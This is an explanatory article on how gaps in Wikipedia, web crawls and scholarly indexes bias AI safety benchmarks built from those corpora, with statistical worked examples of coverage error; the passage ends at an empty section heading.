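# How gaps in encyclopedias, textbooks and web text shape AI safety evaluations

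## How reference texts become safety tests

An AI safety evaluation is a test that estimates how much harm an AI model might do, for instance by giving false information or helping someone with a dangerous request. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text and write text in reply. A benchmark is a test with a set task and scoring rule, so that people can compare models. A good benchmark needs many questions, and having experts write them is slow and expensive, so research teams often generate them automatically from existing text, such as Wikipedia, textbooks and web pages. The text that supplies the questions or answers is a reference corpus, and a test made this way is a corpus-built evaluation.

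Reference texts treat some countries, languages and professions at length and barely mention others. In survey statistics, the target population is everything a result should describe, such as all the questions users might ask a chatbot. The sampling frame is the list from which testers draw their items, so a subject missing from the frame cannot appear in the test. A coverage gap exists where the reference texts omit part of the target population or treat it thinly.

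### Three jobs for a corpus

A reference corpus can supply the list of topics, the facts that go into the questions, and the answer key.

Choosing topics is the least visible of these jobs. To build *HalluLens*, a test of how often models make things up, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) started with an existing set of 44,754 Wikipedia pages marked "good quality". They sorted the pages into ten groups by how central each page is in Wikipedia's network of links, then drew 500 from each group. The Russian search company Yandex reports in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) that it took articles from Russian-language online encyclopedias only if they often appeared in its search results. It drew a second set of questions from users' search queries, which do not depend on an encyclopedia. A language model can also write the topic list. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at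 Scale* (2025), a model started from five headings (science, business, law, education and culture) and split each into ever narrower subtopics until it had about 3,200. The search for test material did not cover any topic missing from that list.

*IRB* (2026) is a clear example of a test that gets its facts from a reference text. It takes Wikipedia sentences that cite a source, breaks them into smaller facts and turns those into questions. The correct answers and the collection of documents for checking them also come from the same Wikipedia articles.

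When a reference text omits a subject, a test that draws its topics or facts from that text loses a question, and nobody notices. If the test uses the text as its answer key instead, the question stays, but a correct answer can count as an error.

Developers also train the models on much the same text. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models have learned from Wikipedia, so they treat a wrong answer as a hallucination, meaning output that does not agree with the training data, rather than as ignorance. Models probably know little about subjects that Wikipedia neglects, and the test is likely to skip those subjects too. In the team's results, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet made up more answers about the least central pages, while other models declined to answer more often. For questions that need a long answer, the team left out the five least central groups of pages because too many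 refusals would have made hallucination hard to measure. That choice is sensible for the purpose, but the resulting score covers only the better-connected half of an already selective list.

### From an article to a score

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) published an unusually complete pipeline in *RippleBench*, including the instructions they gave the language model at each stage. They built it to find out what else a model loses when engineers make it forget something, but most of its steps would work for any test built from a corpus. One of their harmless starting topics is photosynthesis. The steps and settings below are theirs, but the sample question and marks are invented for illustration.

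The first step is to choose topics. The team picked photosynthesis by hand, as one of 100 school-level subjects. For a more specialised test, they gave a language model existing exam questions and told it to "Give a specific, searchable Wikipedia topic name" for each. Missing articles first change the result at this step, because if a subject has no article, the model has to use some other title for it or the subject drops out.

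Next, a program looks for articles related to photosynthesis. It converts every article in the English Wikipedia into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and ranks the articles by how close their numbers are to those for photosynthesis. The closest articles are its semantic neighbours. The program returns about a thousand titles however many relevant articles exist, so when a relevant article is missing, the next title moves up and the list stays the same length. The same rank can therefore indicate different degrees of relevance for different topics. As Rinberg and colleagues point out, the 400th article from influenza may still be closely related to it, while the 50th from the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be only loosely related to them.

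A language model then reads each article and extracts its most important facts, with a target of five to ten. From the article on photosynthesis, it might take the fact that plants release oxygen in the process. A thin article gives it fewer facts to choose from, and a fact that Wikipedia's editors left out cannot become a question.

The model writes five multiple-choice questions from these facts, each with four options. One question might be "Which gas do plants release during photosynthesis?" The right answer is oxygen, and the model adds three plausible wrong ones, such as nitrogen, methane and hydrogen. Every article gets five questions, no matter how much there is to know about its subject. If a fact in the article is wrong or out of date, the answer based on it will be too.

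Grading is mechanical, since a program only has to compare letters. Suppose the original model gets all five photosynthesis questions right and the altered model gets four. Their accuracies are 1.0 and 0.8, and the difference of 0.2 is what Rinberg and colleagues call the knowledge-delta for that topic:

knowledge-delta = accuracy before the change − accuracy after it

A missing article does no further damage at this step, because a multiple-choice question carries its answer with it. Free-form answers are another matter.

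The last step is to average the differences over all topics at the same distance from the starting point. A subject without an article doesn't count toward this average, so applying the average to the whole field assumes that the missing subjects would have scored like the ones present. If they would have scored differently, the result has a coverage error, which is the part of its total error that comes from being unable to sample everything.

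Ordinary quality checks do not catch subjects that have no article. Rinberg and colleagues filtered about 2.7 million rows in their main dataset and removed three because an article was missing and 32 because a page failed to load. Those counts can only include titles the pipeline had already found. The team also paid crowd workers to test the questions. The workers answered 71% to 76% correctly when they could see the extracted facts, compared with 46% to 48% when they could not. This is good evidence that the questions follow from the articles, but the test did not cover subjects without one.

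### Four kinds of safety test

Tests of factual accuracy count the errors a model makes when asked for information. In the short-answer part of *HalluLens*, a second language model compares each reply with the answer taken from Wikipedia and marks it correct, incorrect or unverifiable. A reply is unverifiable if the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. Bang and colleagues count unverifiable replies as hallucinations, reasoning that every question has a known answer.

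Refusal tests measure how often a model declines harmful requests. Two well-known examples are HarmBench and AIR 2024, which takes its categories of harm from regulation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of AIR 2024's requests about self-harm and 80.6% of those about violence and extremism. Encyclopedias matter less for these tests, but someone still has to list the kinds of harm and the requests that represent them, and that list serves as the sampling frame.

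A third group of tests measures hazardous knowledge. The standard example is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its biology part has 1,273 questions. A high score is the worrying result, so the test makes a model look safer when it misses hazardous knowledge the model has. An accuracy test has the same effect when it leaves out subjects the model knows poorly.

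Tests of side effects compare a model before and after a deliberate change. The usual change is unlearning, in which engineers alter a trained model to remove specific knowledge, for example about biological weapons. To check whether it also lost some ordinary medical knowledge, they use a retain set, a collection of questions the model should still be able to answer. Rinberg and colleagues note that the retain set usually comes from a general exam such as MMLU, and that researchers rarely specify how its questions relate to the knowledge they removed.

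### Grading a long answer

A model's biography of a scientist may contain thirty statements, some true and some false, so it can't be marked simply right or wrong like a multiple-choice answer. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of dividing such an answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and checking each against a chosen source. *HalluLens* and other tests have since adapted this method.

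Bang and colleagues give a harmless example of how a grader splits an answer into claims. A model wrote that the Japanese Empress's flag has a similar chrysanthemum design, but smaller and on a white background, and is also square. The grader extracted three claims: the flag has a chrysanthemum, it has a white background, and it is square. It left out the remark about size, so some content can be lost before any checking starts.

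For the original study, Min and colleagues selected 183 people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and took only people who had a Wikipedia page. They asked three AI systems to write a biography of each. A language model made a first division into atomic facts, which human annotators corrected, and a second group of annotators labelled each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. The score of one answer is then

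supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts in the answer

and the FActScore of a model is the average over the prompts it did not decline. ChatGPT, in its 2023 version, scored 58.3%. Its score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest, and every one of them had a page. Since human checking cost about $4 per biography, the team also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from the person's page and has a language model judge each fact. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score.

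One of their labelled examples shows how missing information affects the score. A sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia named three television programmes and became eight atomic facts, four of them supported. The annotators found no support for her appearance in two of the programmes. They then labelled the statements that these two were television shows as irrelevant, because those statements depended on the unsupported ones. Irrelevant facts stay in the total, so the sentence has four supported facts out of eight. The label "not supported" covers both facts that Wikipedia contradicts and facts on which it has no evidence, so an answer can lose credit for two facts because Wikipedia omits one.

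*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates its three assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, all facts matter equally, and pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. None of these is that the source is complete, although the score depends on it. Min and colleagues knew this and chose biographies partly because they judged Wikipedia's coverage of people reasonable. Researchers have since applied the method to other subjects, and someone has to judge the source's coverage again for each one.

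### How benchmark builders choose their questions

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the best evidence on sampling practice, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They report that 27.0% used convenience sampling, taking items from whatever dataset was at hand. Their example is a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger ones. Only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling, which selects items by chance from the whole range of possible items or from each part of it. Nearly half (47.5%) added synthetic examples to make the benchmark bigger.

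These figures are less precise than they look. Elsewhere in the paper, Bean and colleagues state that 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling, while "another 27.0%" combined it with other methods, which would bring the total to 39.3%. They also put the share with items generated by language models at 31.2%, perhaps because synthetic examples can come from other programs too. Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the review leaves out tests that companies release without peer review. I would not rely on the decimals, but on either count convenience sampling was more common than random sampling.

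Random sampling would not be a full cure in any case. A random draw from Wikipedia represents Wikipedia.

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) is much broader but less detailed, covering 14,767 papers from January 2022 to August 2026 that introduce or update a benchmark. Material from generative models appears in 15.6% of the papers from 2022, and in 49.5%, 53.1% and 51.3% of those from the first eight months of 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively. In 2026, 79.0% of the papers also used human writing or real-world records, so models are not writing half of all tests unaided. The share coded as English-only, given in an appendix, was 79.4%, 78.5% and 82.5% for the same three periods.

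A language model assigned all these labels. Wang checked a random sample of 100 papers and confirmed that 99 belonged in the collection, but did not measure how accurate the labels were. "English-only" means that the model identified no other language, though it may have missed one. Several papers may also describe versions of the same benchmark. If one label in twenty were wrong, the small rise in English-only papers could disappear, but the share for 2026 would still be above three quarters even if all those errors were in the same direction.

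Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks made specifically for AI safety and found that 170 tested only known risks that their designers had defined in advance. Benchmark builders could at least tell readers what they left out, but only 72 stated their blind spots.

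## What encyclopedias, textbooks and web text leave out

Benchmark builders need to know what their reference corpus lacks before they can state their benchmarks' blind spots. Researchers have fairly good counts of places, people and languages for Wikipedia, Wikidata and the web. Their measures of academic fields are much weaker, and errors of fact are even harder to count.

### Missing, thin and wrong articles

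*Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata, a database of short machine-readable statements about more than 100 million things. The gaps range from missing entries to missing minor details, and some entries are wrong or out of date. Encyclopedia articles have the same kinds of defects, and each kind harms a test differently.

If Wikipedia has no article on a small town, the test leaves the town out, whatever a model knows about it. If the article is a single sentence naming the district, the town gets onto the topic list and looks covered. RippleBench would then have to draw all five of its questions from that sentence, and a grader would find no support there for most true statements in a long answer. If the article gives the wrong population, a model that has memorised the article gets a point that a model with the right figure loses.

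Counting articles shows which subjects are missing, but not how thinly others are covered. Ripoll and colleagues cite a comparison of Wikidata entries in which Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks had nine times as many as non-Western ones. All these artists had entries, so a count would have made them look equally well covered.

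### Places

*The Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia*, from the Oxford Internet Institute, maps 3,336,473 articles that had geographic coordinates in 44 language editions in November 2012. Slightly more than half were about places, people and events inside a circle over Europe that covers about 2.5% of the world's land. Africa, with 20% of the world's land and 14% of its population, had about 2.6% of the articles.

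The map counts each language's article separately, so a French village with pages in ten languages counts ten times. This favours Europe, which has many large editions. Articles inside the circle were also slightly shorter than the rest, averaging 419 words against 455. Length is a crude measure, partly because some languages use more words than others, but the main problem outside Europe seems to have been missing articles more than short ones.

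Dittus and Graham (2019), in *Wikipedia's Global Geography*, repeated the exercise with data from early 2018. They found more than 7 million coordinates across about 300 languages and described coverage as much improved but still highly unequal. Their "tenfold increase" compares the new map with an older one of about 700,000 points from the English edition alone, so some of the growth comes from adding languages, as they acknowledge. They give no new share for Africa or the European circle, so the 2012 percentages still lack an update from the same team. Data that could be used for an update exist. By January 2025, Meta-Wiki's *Research:Knowledge Gaps Index/Measurement/Content*, a Wikimedia project page, listed monthly datasets on gaps in geography, gender and age, though its measure of the language gap was still in progress.

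More recently, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, counted how often countries were mentioned in the captions of five image collections, one of them from the English Wikipedia. A country's share of the mentions closely followed its share of world economic output, with an average correlation of 0.78 (1 would be a perfect match). The United States came first in four collections and Iceland in the fifth. Their program searched for the names of countries, nationalities, capitals and selected cities, so it missed captions that named only a village. It therefore probably undercounted places with few well-known cities.

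### Wikipedia's languages

Wikipedia had 348 active language editions in December 2026, and their sizes have little to do with how many people speak each language. About 3.6 million people in the Philippines speak Waray, and the Waray edition had 1,267,000 articles in October 2026, or roughly one for every three speakers. Bengali has more than 200 million speakers, but its edition had 191,496 articles in September 2026, fewer than one for every thousand speakers.

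Nobody should conclude that Waray speakers have the better encyclopedia. Their edition has about 80 active users, and most of its articles came from a bot, a program that fills in a standard text from a database. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, an audit that reached its final published form in July 2026, measured how common such text is. They took every edition except the English one and applied cleaning steps that engineers normally use on messy web pages. A program first deleted characters from scripts that a language does not use, such as Latin letters in the Cherokee edition. It then removed articles with identical text, and finally near-copies. It judged how close two articles were by their Jaccard similarity, which is

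pieces of text found in both articles ÷ pieces of text found in either

and removed an article as a near-copy if the result was above 0.85.

| Cleaning step | Articles removed | Characters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong script | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Identical text | 1% | 0.16% |
| Near-copies | 28.33% | 8.18% |
| All steps | 29.36% | 11.68% |

The program removed a much larger share of articles than of text because the copies tend to be short. It removed almost 60% of the Yoruba edition's 33,819 articles as identical copies, many of which contained only a single word meaning "reference". In Dagbani, a language of Ghana, 48 pages about different places contained the same sentence. Near-copies made up 80% of the 6.1 million articles in Cebuano, a Philippine language, and 58% of the 1.3 million in Vietnamese. Wealthy countries' editions also had near-copies, and the filter removed 47% of the Swedish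 articles and 35% of the Dutch ones. As a check, Tatariya and colleagues use an earlier estimate that bots created 99% of Cebuano articles and 68% of Swedish ones.

An article count therefore overstates usable coverage, because it counts a one-word page the same as a full biography. The audit could not detect English passages in languages that use the Latin alphabet, though it found some in Assamese, where the article on Alexander Fleming was mostly a copy of the English one. It also did not test whether the articles were accurate.

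In another respect the 29% is too harsh for test builders. Three of the near-copies that Tatariya and colleagues print, from the Pangasinan edition, describe three regions of the Philippines in the same words but with a different population and area for each. Such repetition is poor material for learning a language, but a test builder could still write valid questions from it. The team has good evidence that the deleted text was of little use for training. They trained small models in 50 languages on the full text and on the cleaned text, and most sorted texts by topic about equally well with either. Models trained on random samples as small as the cleaned text did worse. Acehnese was an exception. Its edition has only about 13,000 articles, and the small model did worse when more than half of them were removed, although a larger model already trained on other languages improved.

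Small editions are often clean. Of the languages with the least digital text, 113 have editions in the best of the audit's four quality groups. Someone who builds a test from one of these will mostly find that articles are missing, while in a huge bot-written edition the articles exist but are thin.

In *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, Chen (2026) looked for articles on 150 concepts, such as democracy, DNA and the chemical elements, in 20 language editions. Of the 3,000 possible articles, 154 did not exist and another 47 had openings of fewer than 20 words (or characters, in Chinese, Japanese and Thai). The Swahili edition had usable articles for 71% of the concepts, and every other edition had them for at least 89%. These figures are high, but the test was easy. Chen identified the concepts through their English articles, so the list could not include a subject that matters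 to Swahili speakers but has no English article.

### Web text

Many training datasets and some tests start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Common Crawl publishes a breakdown of its pages by continent, based on the ending of each web address, such as .de for Germany. The figures below are percentages of all pages, and the 2026 figures cover only the first months of the year.

| Region of the web address | 2016 | 2026 |
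|---|---|---|
| Europe | 12.77 | 29.70 |
| Asia | 2.48 | 8.89 |
| South America | 0.81 | 2.97 |
| North America | 0.95 | 1.59 |
| Oceania | 1.09 | 1.48 |
| Africa | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| .com and .net, no region | 68.20 | 44.95 |

The figure for North America is misleadingly low because most American sites use .com. Africa had about 1.3% of the pages whose addresses identify a continent in both years. Its share of the whole archive appears to have more than doubled, mainly because the shares of .com and .net shrank. Some African sites also use .com, so Africa's true share may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to match the continent's share of the world's population, which is nearly a fifth.

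Common Crawl (2024) says its data has "always been biased towards English content". It estimates each language's share by running a detector on every page and counting the main language found. The detector can identify only 160 of the several thousand languages people speak, so it cannot correctly label pages in the others. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) report in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* that Portuguese, the fifth most spoken language in the world, averages about 2% of pages. In one of the three crawls they used, from 2022, it was only 1.15%.

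Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of pages in a 2026 crawl. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127% of pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, has 0.0046%. The automatically generated report takes its page shares from Common Crawl's statistics, but it traced speaker numbers to a source for only seven of the 122 languages, so the total of 1.7 billion is a rough estimate at best.

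Estimates for the whole web are hard to compare with these. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0%, but a website can have one page or a million. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism*, updated in April 2026, estimates that multilingual sites make up 15% of the web and have five languages each on average. English's share depends heavily on how a survey counts such sites.

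### People

*Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026), the newest large count, covers all 6,505,428 people in the database on 6 August 2026. About 80% of the entries state a gender, and 28.71% of those are women. Ripoll and colleagues cite an older finding that women made up less than 22% of Wikidata's items. The two figures may be closer than they look, because women make up about 23% of all the people in Kronk's data when those with no stated gender are included in the total.

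The gender balance varies widely by occupation. Women are 11.2% of the physicists, 14.8% of the computer scientists and 81.4% of the nurses. A test that samples people from Wikidata, as Min and colleagues did for their biographies, will have the same proportions unless its builders correct for them.

Some of the imbalance reflects the world rather than the editors. Wikidata lists no female Catholic priests because the Church does not ordain women. Ripoll and colleagues separate gaps that arise inside Wikidata from those that reflect society or its sources, and they doubt that the second kind are always gaps in the usual sense. The distinction helps editors decide what to fix, but test builders can mostly ignore it, because a test based on the database will miss users' questions about people who aren't in it, whatever the reason for their absence.

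Kronk's geographical figures are also lopsided, but they are based on less data. Western Europe and North America have 14% of the world's population but about 53% of the citizenship statements, though only 38% of the entries have such a statement. Among people whose birthplace Kronk could classify, 2.48% were born in a rural area, compared with 27.4% worldwide. The true gap is probably smaller. Nearly two thirds of the entries name no birthplace, and another 8% name one that Kronk could not classify, often for lack of coordinates. Kronk recommends adding coordinates for small towns and villages, which suggests that many of the unclassified birthplaces are rural.

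### Academic fields, scholarly publishing and textbooks

Nobody has a good measure of how much of an academic field Wikipedia covers. Researchers can compare its coverage of women or Africans with the population, but to measure its coverage of agronomy they would need a list of everything an agronomist might want to know. Ripoll and colleagues found no standard way of measuring gaps even within Wikidata. Many studies count edits, but an entry can have few edits because nobody cares about it or because it needs no more work.

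Researchers have instead compared language editions with one another. *Global Patterns of Knowledge (2025)* used 20 years of editing history from more than 150 editions and found that only some subject areas are evenly developed across languages. Chen converted the opening sections of articles into lists of numbers and measured how far apart the editions were, adjusting for the software's tendency to match some pairs of languages better than others. Articles on science were more alike than those on neutral subjects such as colours and animals, and articles on religion differed most. The answer to a question about martyrdom may therefore depend on which edition supplied it. The distance between two articles does not show whether either is wrong, though, and two articles can match because a mistake in one was translated into the other.

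Scholarly publishing is easier to count because databases index it. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies (2025)* examined about 5.9 million articles and reviews that appear in both Web of Science, a commercial index, and OpenAlex, a free one. Web of Science labels 99.31% of them as English. According to the study, this understates other languages because it leaves out papers that only one index holds, as well as a section of Web of Science with more non-English journals. According to *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex (2024)*, commercial databases are almost entirely in English and do not reflect how much scholars publish in other languages. A test builder who draws on such an index would therefore get almost only English papers.

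Country rankings also depend on the index. According to *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex (2025)*, Indonesia was among the ten most productive countries of 2022 in OpenAlex but not in other datasets. OpenAlex also mislabels some Indonesian, French and Korean papers as English, so a count based on its labels can undercount the non-English papers it contains.

These figures do not apply to textbooks. Textbook authors draw on the research literature and may pass on its gaps, but many countries publish schoolbooks in their own languages, so 99% would be a poor estimate for textbooks. Authors also leave out a great deal on purpose, because a textbook has to fit a course.

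### Why the gaps exist

Editors mostly write about their own surroundings. The Oxford Internet Institute says this habit and the large number of European languages on Wikipedia help explain why the map is concentrated on Europe. A few enthusiasts can also visibly affect a database. Czech speakers are about 0.15% of the world's population, but Czech accounts for over 7% of Wikidata's statements about which languages people use. Kronk calls this notable but does not explain it. A small group of editors may have campaigned to add these statements.

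Johnson and Lescak (2022), who worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, explain in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* that Wikipedia depends on published, reliable sources. A subject that journalists and scholars have ignored is therefore hard to write about, however well local people know it, and know-how that nobody writes down, such as laboratory skill, can't be included. Wikipedia's language editions also disagree about which sources are reliable, so a topic can qualify in one language and fail in another. Wikidata requires people to be notable, and Ripoll and colleagues suggest that it may cover everyday occupations poorly for this reason. These rules make articles more trustworthy, and dropping them would probably fill some gaps but add more inaccurate articles.

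Editors also need access to sources. Johnson and Lescak note that writing a good article is much harder in a language whose books and newspapers are not digital or accessible. Editors may then rely on foreign sources and adopt an outsider's view of their own region. Web archives have a similar problem, since a crawler can only collect pages whose addresses it has. In 2024 Common Crawl began asking speakers of other languages to suggest sites, because its small team speaks only a handful of languages. Common Crawl also cuts off files above a size limit, which was one megabyte until March 2025 and is now five, so a long manual or digital book could lose its later chapters.

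Bots and translation tools fill gaps quickly, but they produce the thin and repetitive articles that the audit found. They also spread the English edition's choice of subjects, because articles are easier to translate out of English than into it. Johnson and Lescak report that many smaller editions let editors start an article from a machine translation, while the English edition allows only a select few to do so.

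After web text is collected, quality filters remove some of it. *AboutMe (2024)* describes two common designs. One scores each page by its similarity to a collection that engineers consider good. The other applies fixed rules about length, repetition, symbols or how often common English words occur. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality? (2022)* reports that many filters use Wikipedia, books and news as examples of good text. The filter it tested favoured writers from cities and from areas with better education, larger schools and more expensive homes.

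*Data Caricatures (2025)* also found that open training collections often underrepresent African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It cites earlier work showing that the banned-word list used to filter C4, a widely used web collection, removes a disproportionate amount of this text. Almeida and colleagues report that one standard set of filtering rules removed about 20% of their Portuguese documents and a second set, taken from C4, removed about 43%. They give no matching figures for English, so these figures don't show that the rules remove a larger share of Portuguese text than of English.

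Wikipedia's defects also affect web collections through language detection. Tatariya and colleagues point out that CCNet, a widely used tool for sorting Common Crawl, uses a language detector trained on Wikipedia. If a language's Wikipedia edition consists largely of placeholders and stray English, the detector learned from poor examples and may mislabel genuine web pages in that language.

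## How a coverage gap biases a measured risk

The error in a test built from Wikipedia depends on how much of the target population Wikipedia leaves out and on how differently the model behaves on the missing part, so counting missing articles is not enough to estimate it. Survey statisticians worked out long ago how these two factors combine, because household surveys also miss people. The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (1990) estimated that the government's Current Population Survey missed 23% of Hispanic males aged 14 and over, and warned of serious bias wherever the missing people are very different from the rest.

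### The coverage-error formula

Suppose the reference corpus covers a share c of the target population. The true failure rate is the average of the two parts, in proportion to their size:

true rate = c × covered rate + (1 − c) × uncovered rate

A test that draws only on the covered part measures the covered rate. Subtracting the true rate from it gives the coverage error:

measured rate − true rate = (1 − c) × (covered rate − uncovered rate)

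If a chatbot answers 2% of questions wrongly on subjects the corpus covers and 10% on other subjects, and c = 0.6, its true failure rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%. The test gives 2%, which is 3.2 percentage points too low, even if every question is fair and every answer is marked correctly.

In practice the testers would know the 2% and perhaps c, but not the 10%. If they know nothing at all about the uncovered part, its failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the true rate could be anything between these bounds:

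lower bound = 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0% = 1.2%

upper bound = 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 100% = 41.2%

The range is 40 points wide, the same as the uncovered share. More questions about covered subjects would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not narrow the range.

The upper bound is hard to believe, since a chatbot that gets 98% of the covered questions right is unlikely to get all the uncovered ones wrong. But testers who want a narrower range have to make some claim about the uncovered subjects. If they can defend the claim that the chatbot fails there at least as often as on covered subjects, and at most five times as often, the range becomes 2% to 5.2%. They can also calculate that the true overall rate would be above 5% only if the uncovered rate were above 9.5%, and readers can judge whether that is plausible.

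Filling part of a gap does not always reduce the error. Suppose editors write articles on half of the missing subjects, and the model fails on only 2% of questions about those. Then c rises to 0.8, but the model fails on 18% of questions about the subjects still missing. The error is 0.2 × (2% − 18%), or −3.2 points, the same as before. *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe* (Gaia, Sala and Respi, 2025) describes a similar worry about web surveys, that the people who remain offline may become less like everyone else as their number shrinks. In the paper's data, from 28 countries between 2010 and 2019, the bias fell over time for most variables, so the problem is worth checking for but is not a general rule.

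### Weighting by use or by harm

The value of c depends on what makes up the target population. For a safety test, that should be the questions people ask or the harm that wrong answers could do, and a count of topics measures neither.

Suppose the corpus covers 600 of 1,000 topics, but 95% of users' questions are about those 600. With the same failure rates as before, the true rate per question is only 2.4%. Now suppose a wrong answer to an uncovered question does ten times as much damage on average, perhaps because more of the uncovered questions are about local medicines or laws. The uncovered questions then get a weight of 50 against 95 for the covered ones, and c falls to 95/145.

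| What c counts | c | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.60 | 5.2% |
| Questions asked | 0.95 | 2.4% |
| Questions weighted by harm | 0.66 | 4.8% |

If a chatbot mostly serves speakers of a language with a small Wikipedia edition, only 30% of their questions might instead be about the covered topics, and the true rate would be 7.6%.

People will disagree about weights for harm, and the factor of ten here is invented. Counting topics doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives an obscure film the same weight as a common illness. Unless the test questions have the same weights as the target population, the test can mismeasure risk even in the part it covers. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology also points out that a vague description of the target population can lead to a faulty sampling frame. Testers cannot calculate c until they have written down whose questions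 the target population includes.

### Why more questions do not remove the bias

The formula above treats a subject as either included or excluded, but selection is often a matter of degree. A long article may give a test builder more usable questions than a short one. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an identity that holds for any kind of selection.

Give every question in the population two numbers. R is 1 if the question is in the test and 0 if it is not, and G is 1 if the model fails the question and 0 if it does not. The measured failure rate is the average of R × G divided by the average of R. Subtracting the true rate, which is the average of G, leaves the covariance of R and G (how far they vary together) divided by the average of R. Writing the covariance as a correlation gives

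error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between selection and failure, f is the share of the population in the test, and σ is the standard deviation of G, which equals √(p × (1 − p)) for a true failure rate p. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the questions were chosen, as long as the grades are correct.

Suppose testers use 1,000 questions out of a possible million, the true failure rate is 10%, and the correlation is −0.005. Then f is 0.001, the square root is about 31.6, and σ is 0.3. The error is −0.005 × 31.6 × 0.3, or about −4.7 percentage points, so the measured failure rate is about 5.3%.

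A correlation of −0.005 can reflect a substantial bias when a test includes only one question in a thousand, because the correlation cannot be large in such a test. Meng gives its limits, and in this example the lowest possible value is about −0.0105, which would occur if the test contained no failures. Here −0.005 means that a question the model fails is half as likely to be included in the test as a question it doesn't fail. With a test of this size, the earlier example, in which the corpus missed 40% of the population, would have a correlation of about −0.0046.

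Meng estimated the value of −0.005 by comparing support for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election with the actual vote. With a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 400. By the same calculation, the 1,000 test questions give an estimate about as accurate as 40 random ones. For AI tests, the −0.005 is only an illustration, because people's willingness to answer a pollster has little to do with which subjects editors write about.

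A bigger test doesn't fix the problem if testers draw the extra questions in the same way, so that questions the model fails are still half as likely to be selected as those it passes. The table shows this for tests of different sizes, with a true failure rate of 10% throughout.

| Questions in the test | Measured failure rate | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.3% | 3.9% to 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 5.3% | 4.8% to 5.7% |
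| 100,000 | 5.3% | 5.1% to 5.4% |

As the test grows, the interval shrinks around the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If the selection works as before, the correlation strengthens as the test grows, to about −0.016 at 10,000 questions, and the error stays the same. Keeping the correlation at −0.005 in the identity would wrongly make the larger tests look nearly unbiased.

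*unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the paradox comes from calculating error bars for sampling error alone instead of total error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a related problem in AI evaluations, where the usual error bars ignore the choice of prompt and of the model that grades the answers. In data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, these error bars contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. Messing's method corrects for those choices but not for missing subjects, which Messing treats as a separate problem that requires outside data.

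### A simulation with real conversations

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (September 2026), Kawano, Li and Parker show the paradox in data where the truth is known. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 chatbot responses from 1 to 100. The participants saw several responses at a time and picked one to continue with. On average, they rated the responses they picked 81.7 and the ones they rejected 54.1.

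The team drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to be selected as the others, then calculated averages and 95% intervals as if the samples were fully random. They repeated this 100 times and compared the results with the true averages in 63 groups, one for each combination of chatbot and type of conversation. The samples made people look less satisfied than they were, and the selection rule implies an error of about four points on the scale. When the sample contained 5% of the responses, the correlation between selection and rating was only about 0.03. With larger samples the error persisted, and the share of intervals that contained the true average fell well below 95%. Predicted ratings from another language model did not solve the problem, because the model scored rejected responses only about five points lower than the others.

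Kawano and colleagues chose the selection rule to match the bias of a typical opt-in online survey panel. The simulation is therefore good evidence of how such a bias affects averages and error bars, but it does not measure the bias in any existing safety test. A gap in a reference corpus is also harder to correct, because weighting cannot add questions that had no chance of selection. In the simulation, every PRISM response had some chance of selection, so an analyst who knew those chances could correct the average by weighting the responses.

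### Which way the bias goes

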